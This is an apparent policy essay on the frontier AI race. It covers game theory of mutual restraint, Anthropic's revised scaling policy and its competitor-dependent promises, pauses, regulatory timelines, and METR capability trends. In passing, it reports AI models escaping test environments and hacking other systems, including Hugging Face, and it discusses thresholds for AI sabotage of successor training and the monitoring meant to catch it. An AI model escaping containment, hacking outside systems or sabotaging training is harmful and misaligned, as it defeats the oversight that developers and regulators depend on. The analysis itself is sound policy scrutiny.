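In *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), study how trust affects a race between two firms. The technology is so dangerous that each firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. Each also suspects that the other may be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when both are willing to stop. When trust is high, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever.

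### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how much depends on that expectation. Alder and Cedar, the two careful developers from the earlier examples, each decide whether to show restraint or proceed. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for them, with the danger already counted.

| | Cedar restrains | Cedar proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | Alder 4, Cedar 4 | Alder 0, Cedar 3 |
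| Alder proceeds | Alder 3, Cedar 0 | Alder 2, Cedar 2 |

Let p be the probability, in Alder's estimation, that Cedar will restrain itself. Alder can then expect

4p from restraint, and 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 from proceeding

Restraint is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, that is, when p is above 2/3. Alder should therefore hold back if it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Cedar will do the same, but proceed if it thinks the chance is 60 per cent.

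Now suppose that proceeding alone gives a developer 5 instead of 3. Alder can expect 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2 from proceeding. The 4p it can expect from not proceeding is larger only if p is above 2, which is impossible. Alder should therefore proceed even if it is certain that Cedar will not. This version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers proceed and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if neither had proceeded.

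The AI race is often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger, which can change the answer. For example, if winning alone is worth 5 but carries a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth 0, its average value is 3, which may be less than the value of mutual restraint. A developer that takes the danger seriously may therefore do better by holding back if its rival does too, while a rival that dismisses the danger may still do better by racing.

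Some chief executives talk as though they were in the first game. In January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. These answers committed them to nothing, and even a sincere executive might feel differently if they could gain a lead in secret. But the answers suggest that the main obstacle is p, and Amodei himself said that an agreement would be hard to enforce.

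A developer that announces it is ready to relax its restraint can lower its rival's estimate of the chance that it will hold back. Suppose Alder and Cedar each think there is a 75 per cent chance that the other will hold back. Restraint is worth 3 to each and proceeding is worth 2.75, so both hold back. Alder then publishes a clause that lets it proceed if it predicts that Cedar is about to. Cedar worries that Alder might predict wrongly or use the clause as an excuse, and lowers its estimate to 60 per cent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 to Cedar and proceeding is worth 2.6. Cedar therefore proceeds, as Alder predicted, but only because Alder published the clause.

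A conditional promise can instead encourage restraint. Suppose Alder promises to hold back for as long as Cedar verifiably does, and to resume immediately if Cedar stops. Cedar can no longer expect to get 3 by proceeding alone, since Alder would soon follow and both would get 2. Cedar would do better to hold back and get 4. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and Alder responds to what Cedar actually does. OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm what a rival has done, comes closer to this than Anthropic's old footnote, which allowed Anthropic to act on a prediction.

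### The people who had relied on the promise

The February rewrite also affected how much anyone could rely on Anthropic's later promises. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then rules and now works at Anthropic, defended the change. He said he had always regarded the original policy as a first version, and that a completely new way of managing risk was bound to change fundamentally. He thought such policies were mainly meant to lead to regulation. But political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of his hopes, and he believed a company that asked for too much in that climate could do damage.

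Karnofsky can point to his own earlier primer, which suggested that voluntary commitments might contain "escape clauses" letting a developer drop them if someone who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's footnote had contained similar language since October 2024. Karnofsky also argued that the old policy created bad incentives. This is plausible, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model has not quite crossed a threshold if declaring that it has might force their company to stop.

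Critics replied that Anthropic's employees had described the policy differently. One outsider recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had presented it as a way to bind the company in advance. Others said people had taken the promise into account when choosing where to work. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepted that these complaints were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

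The documents support both sides to some extent. Anthropic had always kept the power to amend its policy, and it disclosed the exception in footnote 17. But the exception applied only if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not say in its February announcement that any developer was in that position. It removed the commitment because of a general judgement about politics, testing and feasibility, which the footnote did not mention.

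Another critic objected to treating political will as something a company cannot influence. If a leading developer told the public that a pause was possible and desirable, governments might become more willing to arrange one. When the developer instead says that pausing alone is useless and drops its own promise, it may help create the political climate it complains about. Its prediction is then self-fulfilling in the same way as the one in the game, with governments in Cedar's place.

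Mowshowitz's criticism of the race to the top also bears on the argument, because he believes that Anthropic's speed makes its rivals go faster. If he is right, they should feel less pressure when Anthropic slows down, so its restraint would achieve something even if nobody admired it. Anthropic's defenders say its good practices influence the whole industry, so they need to explain why restraint, the most demanding of those practices, would influence nobody.

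By the autumn, the criticism had spread well beyond specialists. On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organizers cited the decision to drop the commitment to pause, and said that Anthropic was warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI to develop faster. The statement shows that breaking a promise of restraint has drawbacks too, although such a mixed group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

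### When developers did hold back

Developers restrained themselves several times in 2026 without any promise that their rivals would do the same. These cases are the best available test of the futility argument, though none was as long or as open-ended as the pause Anthropic once promised.

The most disruptive case was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which it disclosed in August after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The pause was costly, but OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards and was still among the leading developers in November, so a company can evidently stop some of its most important work for two weeks without losing its lead.

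The episode is weak evidence of how rivals respond to a pause. Two weeks was hardly enough time for them to notice it, decide to match it and act. OpenAI was also repairing its own security, so a competitor without that problem had no obvious reason to join.

Anthropic delayed general access to its Mythos-class models. This was a milder kind of restraint, because a developer that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it internally and train its successor. Withholding the model keeps it away from attackers but may not slow the race. OpenAI similarly restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities in September, although its own framework gave it sufficient reason to do so.

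In the same month, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. So one company's leader changed what his rivals said in public, though changing how fast they train their models is much harder.

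On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN, 2026). He also disclosed a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Models already on sale were not affected.

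Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. This was a sacrifice, but investors did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026, Fortune) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. Still, the market reaction does not support the idea that a company is immediately punished for pausing.

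Under Gan's model, a delay of this length might do a developer little harm. In his main example, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three otherwise level developers arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33 to about 31 per cent. A year's delay would reduce it to about 17 per cent, so the case against pausing is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one.

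Anthropic's behaviour fits this distinction better than it fits the claim that restraint alone achieves nothing. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wants to see in law, which makes sense only if he expects the example to influence someone. For Anthropic, the delay also has an advantage over the old promise because the company chose the start date and approximate length, whereas a pause under the old policy would have lasted until the safeguards were ready.

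It is too early to know whether rivals will follow. Only five days had passed by 5 December, too little time for a competitor to reschedule a large training run, let alone for outsiders to find out about it. Developers outside the United States may respond differently. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Greater interest in safety does not necessarily mean that developers there are willing to slow down.

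Even if OpenAI delayed its next model, Anthropic's example might not be the reason. Employees at both companies are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, and have been pressuring their employers. That pressure could lead both companies to slow down at about the same time without either influencing the other.

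## The assumption that governments will act in time

Anthropic says it cannot promise to adopt, on its own, the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Those safeguards depend on others to act, and only governments have the power to bring most of them about.

### What the plans leave to governments

The developers' plans leave four main jobs to governments. Anthropic is the most explicit about them, in version 3.4 of its policy.

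| Job | Plans that rely on it | Fallback if governments do not act |
|---|---|---|
| Bind all developers to the same rules | Anthropic's, openly; Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's, in effect | Anthropic follows its own, less demanding plan; OpenAI has its competitor clause; Google DeepMind's agenda has none |
| Judge whether safety arguments are good enough | Anthropic's | Auditors or standards bodies might do it by voluntary agreement |
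| Help defend model weights against states | Anthropic's | Anthropic researches better security but guarantees nothing |
| Deal with other countries | Anthropic's; OpenAI's, for any joint pause | None in either plan |

Anthropic would like third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer. These third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that in the shorter term, auditors and standards bodies might enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements. But a developer that disliked the auditors' verdict could leave the arrangement.

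Anthropic's rules show how far voluntary review currently goes. The company promises an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

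Outside reviewers may also be unable to show the public what they saw. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. A government regulator would have to keep many of the same secrets, but unlike METR, it could act on what it saw.

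As RAND's report on weight theft warned, companies are unlikely to manage the third job alone, which is protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only to fund and complete research projects on unconventional kinds of security. It also says that developers under a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If governments agreed on common rules, developers would therefore have fewer potential thieves to guard against.

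The only international measure Anthropic asks for in its policy is that governments harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Its chief executive, Amodei, went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, proposing a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their AI rules, share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it does not, he wants the coalition to be able to contain and outcompete the repressive governments outside it. The race between the two groups would then continue.

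Anthropic's plan for models that could help design new chemical or biological weapons also leaves a smaller task to governments. Besides extending its existing protections, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to the threat early, and share this work with policymakers. Anthropic can keep this promise even if policymakers do nothing, but in that case nobody will detect an attack any sooner.

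### From noticing a risk to enforcing a rule

Governments can act in time only if someone notices a risk, lawmakers pass a rule, the rule takes effect, and an authority enforces it. A long delay at any step can make their response too late.

Noticing the risk is difficult. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become capable of producing biological weapons or of dangerous autonomous behavior, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, hoping that developers' disclosures would help lawmakers write better rules later. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad laws, but it means going through the four steps twice, once for the transparency law and again for the rule that limits the danger.

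The main measures have moved at very different speeds:

| Measure | Passed or signed | Takes effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
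| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2025 | European Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | None |

California's law took effect about three months after the governor signed it. It could take effect that quickly because it mostly requires developers to publish and follow policies the largest ones had already written. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will allow only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and has already opened registration for the developers its law covers.

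Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law.

The EU took the longest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. But these powers are the strongest. As The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

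The Commission seems ready to use these powers quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, in a story carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, four months after its powers began.

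Investigating an incident cannot prevent it, although it may deter the next one. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU will have acted in time, but its law will not apply to one of the most dangerous things developers do.

### The White House Accord

Governments can act much faster when they do not have to pass a law. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump ordered the government on the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the accord's name does not indicate how capable the models are.

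The one-page Accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Its vague reference to future laws or regulations leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

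The Accord originally had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
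- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company can hire one on time and still wait a long time for a result. The standards due in January are internal. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish safety frameworks, are not among the six signatories, and neither are the Chinese developers or Mistral.

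The Accord therefore does little of what the plans need from governments. It gives six companies the same deadlines but does not require any of them to comply. Its auditors could help by judging safety arguments, but only if the companies show them enough information and listen to their conclusions. The published deadlines do not mention state hackers or other countries.

The quickest measures, the Accord and SB 53, leave most of their content to the developers, while the audits in Illinois and the Commission's powers took much longer to arrive. Five measures are too few to establish that stricter measures take longer, and New York's law is a partial exception, since it resembles California's but takes about a year to come into force. Still, a plan that needs governments to be both quick and strict depends on a combination that has been rare so far.

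### Five doublings before the first audits

Whether 18 months is a long time to wait for an audit depends on how fast AI changes in the meantime. Time horizons are one way to estimate this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

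Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits start about 18 months later. That gives

18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

If the trend holds, the best models at the start of the audits will handle tasks 32 times as long as the best models could when the governor signed the law. By November 2026, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, they would reach about 350 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work, by January 2028.

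The calculation helps explain why lawmakers struggle to start early enough. Suppose a danger arrives when models can do a month of work, or 167 hours, and lawmakers need 30 months to get from noticing the danger to enforcing a rule against it. In 30 months, the amount of work models can do doubles 8.3 times, growing by a factor of about 320. Lawmakers would therefore have to start when the best models could do about half an hour of work. Amodei says that in the early years, AI looked to many people more like the latest consumer app than something that might reshape the world.

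#### How firm the factor of 32 is

The doubling-time estimate is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But small changes compound over five doublings, so a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter would change the factor of 32 to 23 or 47. The factor also depends on which period one extrapolates from. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, which would give a factor of only about 7.

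The trend could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in METR's assessment of Anthropic, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up. If the doubling time fell to three months, the increase over 18 months would be 64-fold.

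The same proportional increase in an AI model's time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed that range some time ago, so the next 32-fold increase may require more progress than an earlier one did.

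#### What the factor measures

A 32-fold increase in task length does not make models 32 times as dangerous or useful. METR warned in January that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work people can automate, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen than for software tasks.

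Real work inside AI companies seems harder for models than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on models' performance inside the two companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation predicted. METR's own new tests also suggest that real work is harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

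This is a good reason to doubt that AI will be doing months of office work by 2028. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, and models are improving fastest on tasks whose results they can check.

The comparison also leaves out what a law can do before its last provision takes effect. Developers may prepare for SB 315's audits long before 2028, and the rest of the law applies a year before the audits do. Some laws can also keep up with AI without new legislation. Under SB 53, a developer can update its framework in weeks, though it can weaken the framework just as fast.

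A doubling time shows how fast AI is advancing but not when it will become dangerous. Cybersecurity offers a more direct test of whether governments act in time, because OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. On that day, SB 53 was in force and the Commission had held its powers for a month, but the laws in New York and Illinois had not taken effect and the Accord did not exist. Governments therefore had some rules in place in time for the most severe cyber risks, but the US rules mainly required companies to publish and follow their own policies.

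### Signs of progress and of retreat

Anthropic had built its policy around the assumption that governments would act in time, so its account of rewriting that policy in February is important evidence against the assumption. The company had hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help. But it found that government engagement was "not something that is happening organically" as AI crossed thresholds.

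Four months later, Amodei was more hopeful. He thought policymakers were unusually open to action, largely because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had exposed serious cybersecurity risks. But he also compared governments to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thought AI might go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses" in that time. He still worried that policymakers' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

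Neither statement comes from a neutral observer. Slow government action was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping a burdensome promise. The company also wants new laws, so it has an interest in stressing how far behind the existing ones are. Still, events since February partly support the more hopeful statement. By Anthropic's account, the federal government had no significant safety measures under way when the company wrote its announcement. By the end of September, the government had the Accord and a new order on reviewing frontier models.

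The order also shows how easily a government can reverse itself. PPC Land described it as reviving a safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. A rule has to stay in force as well as arrive in time. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but the same president or the next one can cancel it just as quickly.

State laws are harder to undo, but federal politicians have tried. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have kept legislating anyway. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed its own law the following year. But the federal efforts make it less certain that state laws will still be in force when developers most need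 to obey them.

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented the Accord, the vice president praised its approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A developer whose plan depends on binding American rules is therefore relying on a government that has said it prefers not to make them.

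On balance, governments are acting sooner than Anthropic feared in February, but mostly on the easier parts of what the plans need, such as requiring developers to publish their policies and report incidents. In June, Amodei asked for a federal authority to have the power to block dangerous models, but no US measure in the timetable grants that power. The EU comes closest, but its powers don't protect weights from foreign hackers or bring China into an agreement.

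### How developers' lobbying affects the outcome

Developers can influence whether governments act in time. A company whose safety plan depends on government action makes that plan less likely to work if it lobbies against each specific measure.

Industry pressure seems to have weakened the June order. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days to review a frontier model, but the final order allows 30. Craig McDonogh, the founder of Ethicore Advisors, told PPC Land that Trump delayed signing the order after the industry pushed back, and that Sacks was among the objectors. This does not show that any particular frontier developer asked for the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026), but they might have welcomed the longer review too.

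A shorter review would have some advantages. At the rate of progress METR reports, a 90-day wait is nearly a full doubling, and it would leave people who defend computer systems without the best available tools during that time. But a reviewer with 30 days would struggle to run slower tests, such as the laboratory trial on biological risks that Anthropic supported.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is an older and more consequential example. It would have required developers of the largest models to have independent audits every year from January 2026, two years before Illinois will require them. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Amodei had mixed feelings and wrote two public letters about it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly for the industry's reasons and partly for his own.

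Amodei defends his position by arguing that fixed requirements age badly. He says that under Anthropic's own policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can correct its own policy much more easily than a legislature can correct a law. This is a fair argument against a badly written bill, and a developer can make it in good faith, but developers have to weigh it against the risks of waiting. The federal rules that OpenAI preferred in 2024 had still not become law by the end of 2026.

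OpenAI still says it wants governments involved. When Trump signed the June order, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", with advice from experts and the public. Companies also have a practical reason to prefer one national law to many state laws, because fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. This preference delays regulation only if its supporters block state laws before a national one exists.

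Leading AI developers and their executives are now funding both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is using his own money, not the company's, as a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns for a single national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It also backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals on testing frontier models and on job losses. Anthropic's lobbying is partly self-interested, since the company would benefit if its rivals had to match its safeguards, but it also makes governments more likely to act in time, as the company's plans assume they will.

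If Anthropic ever justifies going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its policy also requires it to disclose what it did to encourage regulation.

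## What the plans commit to once their conditions are counted

That disclosure rule comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Some of the policy's promises apply regardless of what other developers do, while others apply only if Anthropic's competitors are careful or far behind.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic sets out four capability thresholds in a table. For each one, it lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. In shortened form:

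| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | A similar argument that also covers well-funded teams |
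| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors | Report on the systems' abilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, better attack testing, and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the models themselves |

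Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. It does not say it expects to meet the standard for new weapons. On automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, infers that Anthropic presumably doesn't expect to meet the standard where it doesn't say so.

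The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is widest for automated research. It plans to log its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. It recommends a much stronger standard, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, would get no significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe.

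In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and might lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new policy, it starts from less demanding safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

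The conditions for that strengthening are in Appendix A of the policy, which contains three promises:

- Anthropic in the lead: this applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
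- Competitors have strong safety measures: this applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- General upleveling: this applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

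A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross that threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, the gain in a year would be

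9 × 9 = 81

times. Anthropic compares the speed both with what it would expect if AI were contributing little to the research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions.

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the actual rate of progress doubles. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate, but AI systems doing research kept it unchanged. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering either of the promises that can require a delay.

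#### Whether the conditions already apply

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model, its newest release at the time, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

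It is unclear whether this determination triggers Appendix A. The appendix refers to a highly capable model that Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop, whereas Anthropic's conclusion was about its progress in general. A company that expects its next models to dramatically accelerate progress may well be about to develop such a model. But as Zinner notes, Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when they would arrive, and it was still "evaluating the implications".

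Anthropic and its outside reviewers have also disagreed about how close earlier models came to the threshold. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the unredacted report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The uncertainty in such estimates is surely larger than the 0.03 separating this one from a factor of two.

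If Anthropic does have a highly capable model before anyone else, its promise to delay lasts only as long as its lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the lead will probably be less than a month. If Anthropic needed three months to build its safety argument and a competitor were three weeks behind, the promise would delay Anthropic by about three weeks, after which it could go ahead without the argument. Such a pause is useful, but it is short when the race is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, the leader similarly pauses until its rival catches up.

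### Four situations

The table shows what each developer's text requires in four hypothetical situations. In all four, the developer has a model that needs stronger safeguards than the developer can yet provide. For Anthropic's current policy, the model is also highly capable.

| Situation | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
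| The developer has a clear lead | Hold back until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead | Follow its normal rules | Follow its normal rules |
| All rivals have strong safeguards | Hold back until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches the rivals | Follow its normal rules | Follow its normal rules |
| One rival has weak safeguards | May lower its safeguards if the rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, and poses a serious risk | No duty to delay, unless it has a clear lead | May lower its safeguards after confirming the facts, within limits | May lower its security level if a similarly capable model is publicly available with weaker security |
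| The developer cannot tell | Hold back, unless it predicts that a careless rival is about to pass a threshold | No duty to delay | Follow its normal rules | Follow its normal rules, though it sets no standard of proof for the exception |

If OpenAI cannot tell how careful its rivals are, it must keep its safeguards in place, because its framework lets it lower them only after it has rigorously confirmed what a rival has done. Anthropic's current policy has the opposite default, since Appendix A obliges the company to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence and otherwise leaves it free to continue.

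A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. It assumes 100 occasions on which a developer without a clear lead might want to go ahead. All its rivals are careful on 50 of them, and one is careless on the other 50. In each group, the developer can establish the truth 30 per cent of the time. Under a rule like OpenAI's, it could consider lowering its safeguards on 15 occasions and would remain bound on the other 85. Under a rule like Anthropic's, it would have to delay on 15 occasions and could continue on the other 85.

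The 30 per cent figure is invented, but such doubt is normal. Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of the scenarios in Appendix A applies, and will have to use its best judgment.

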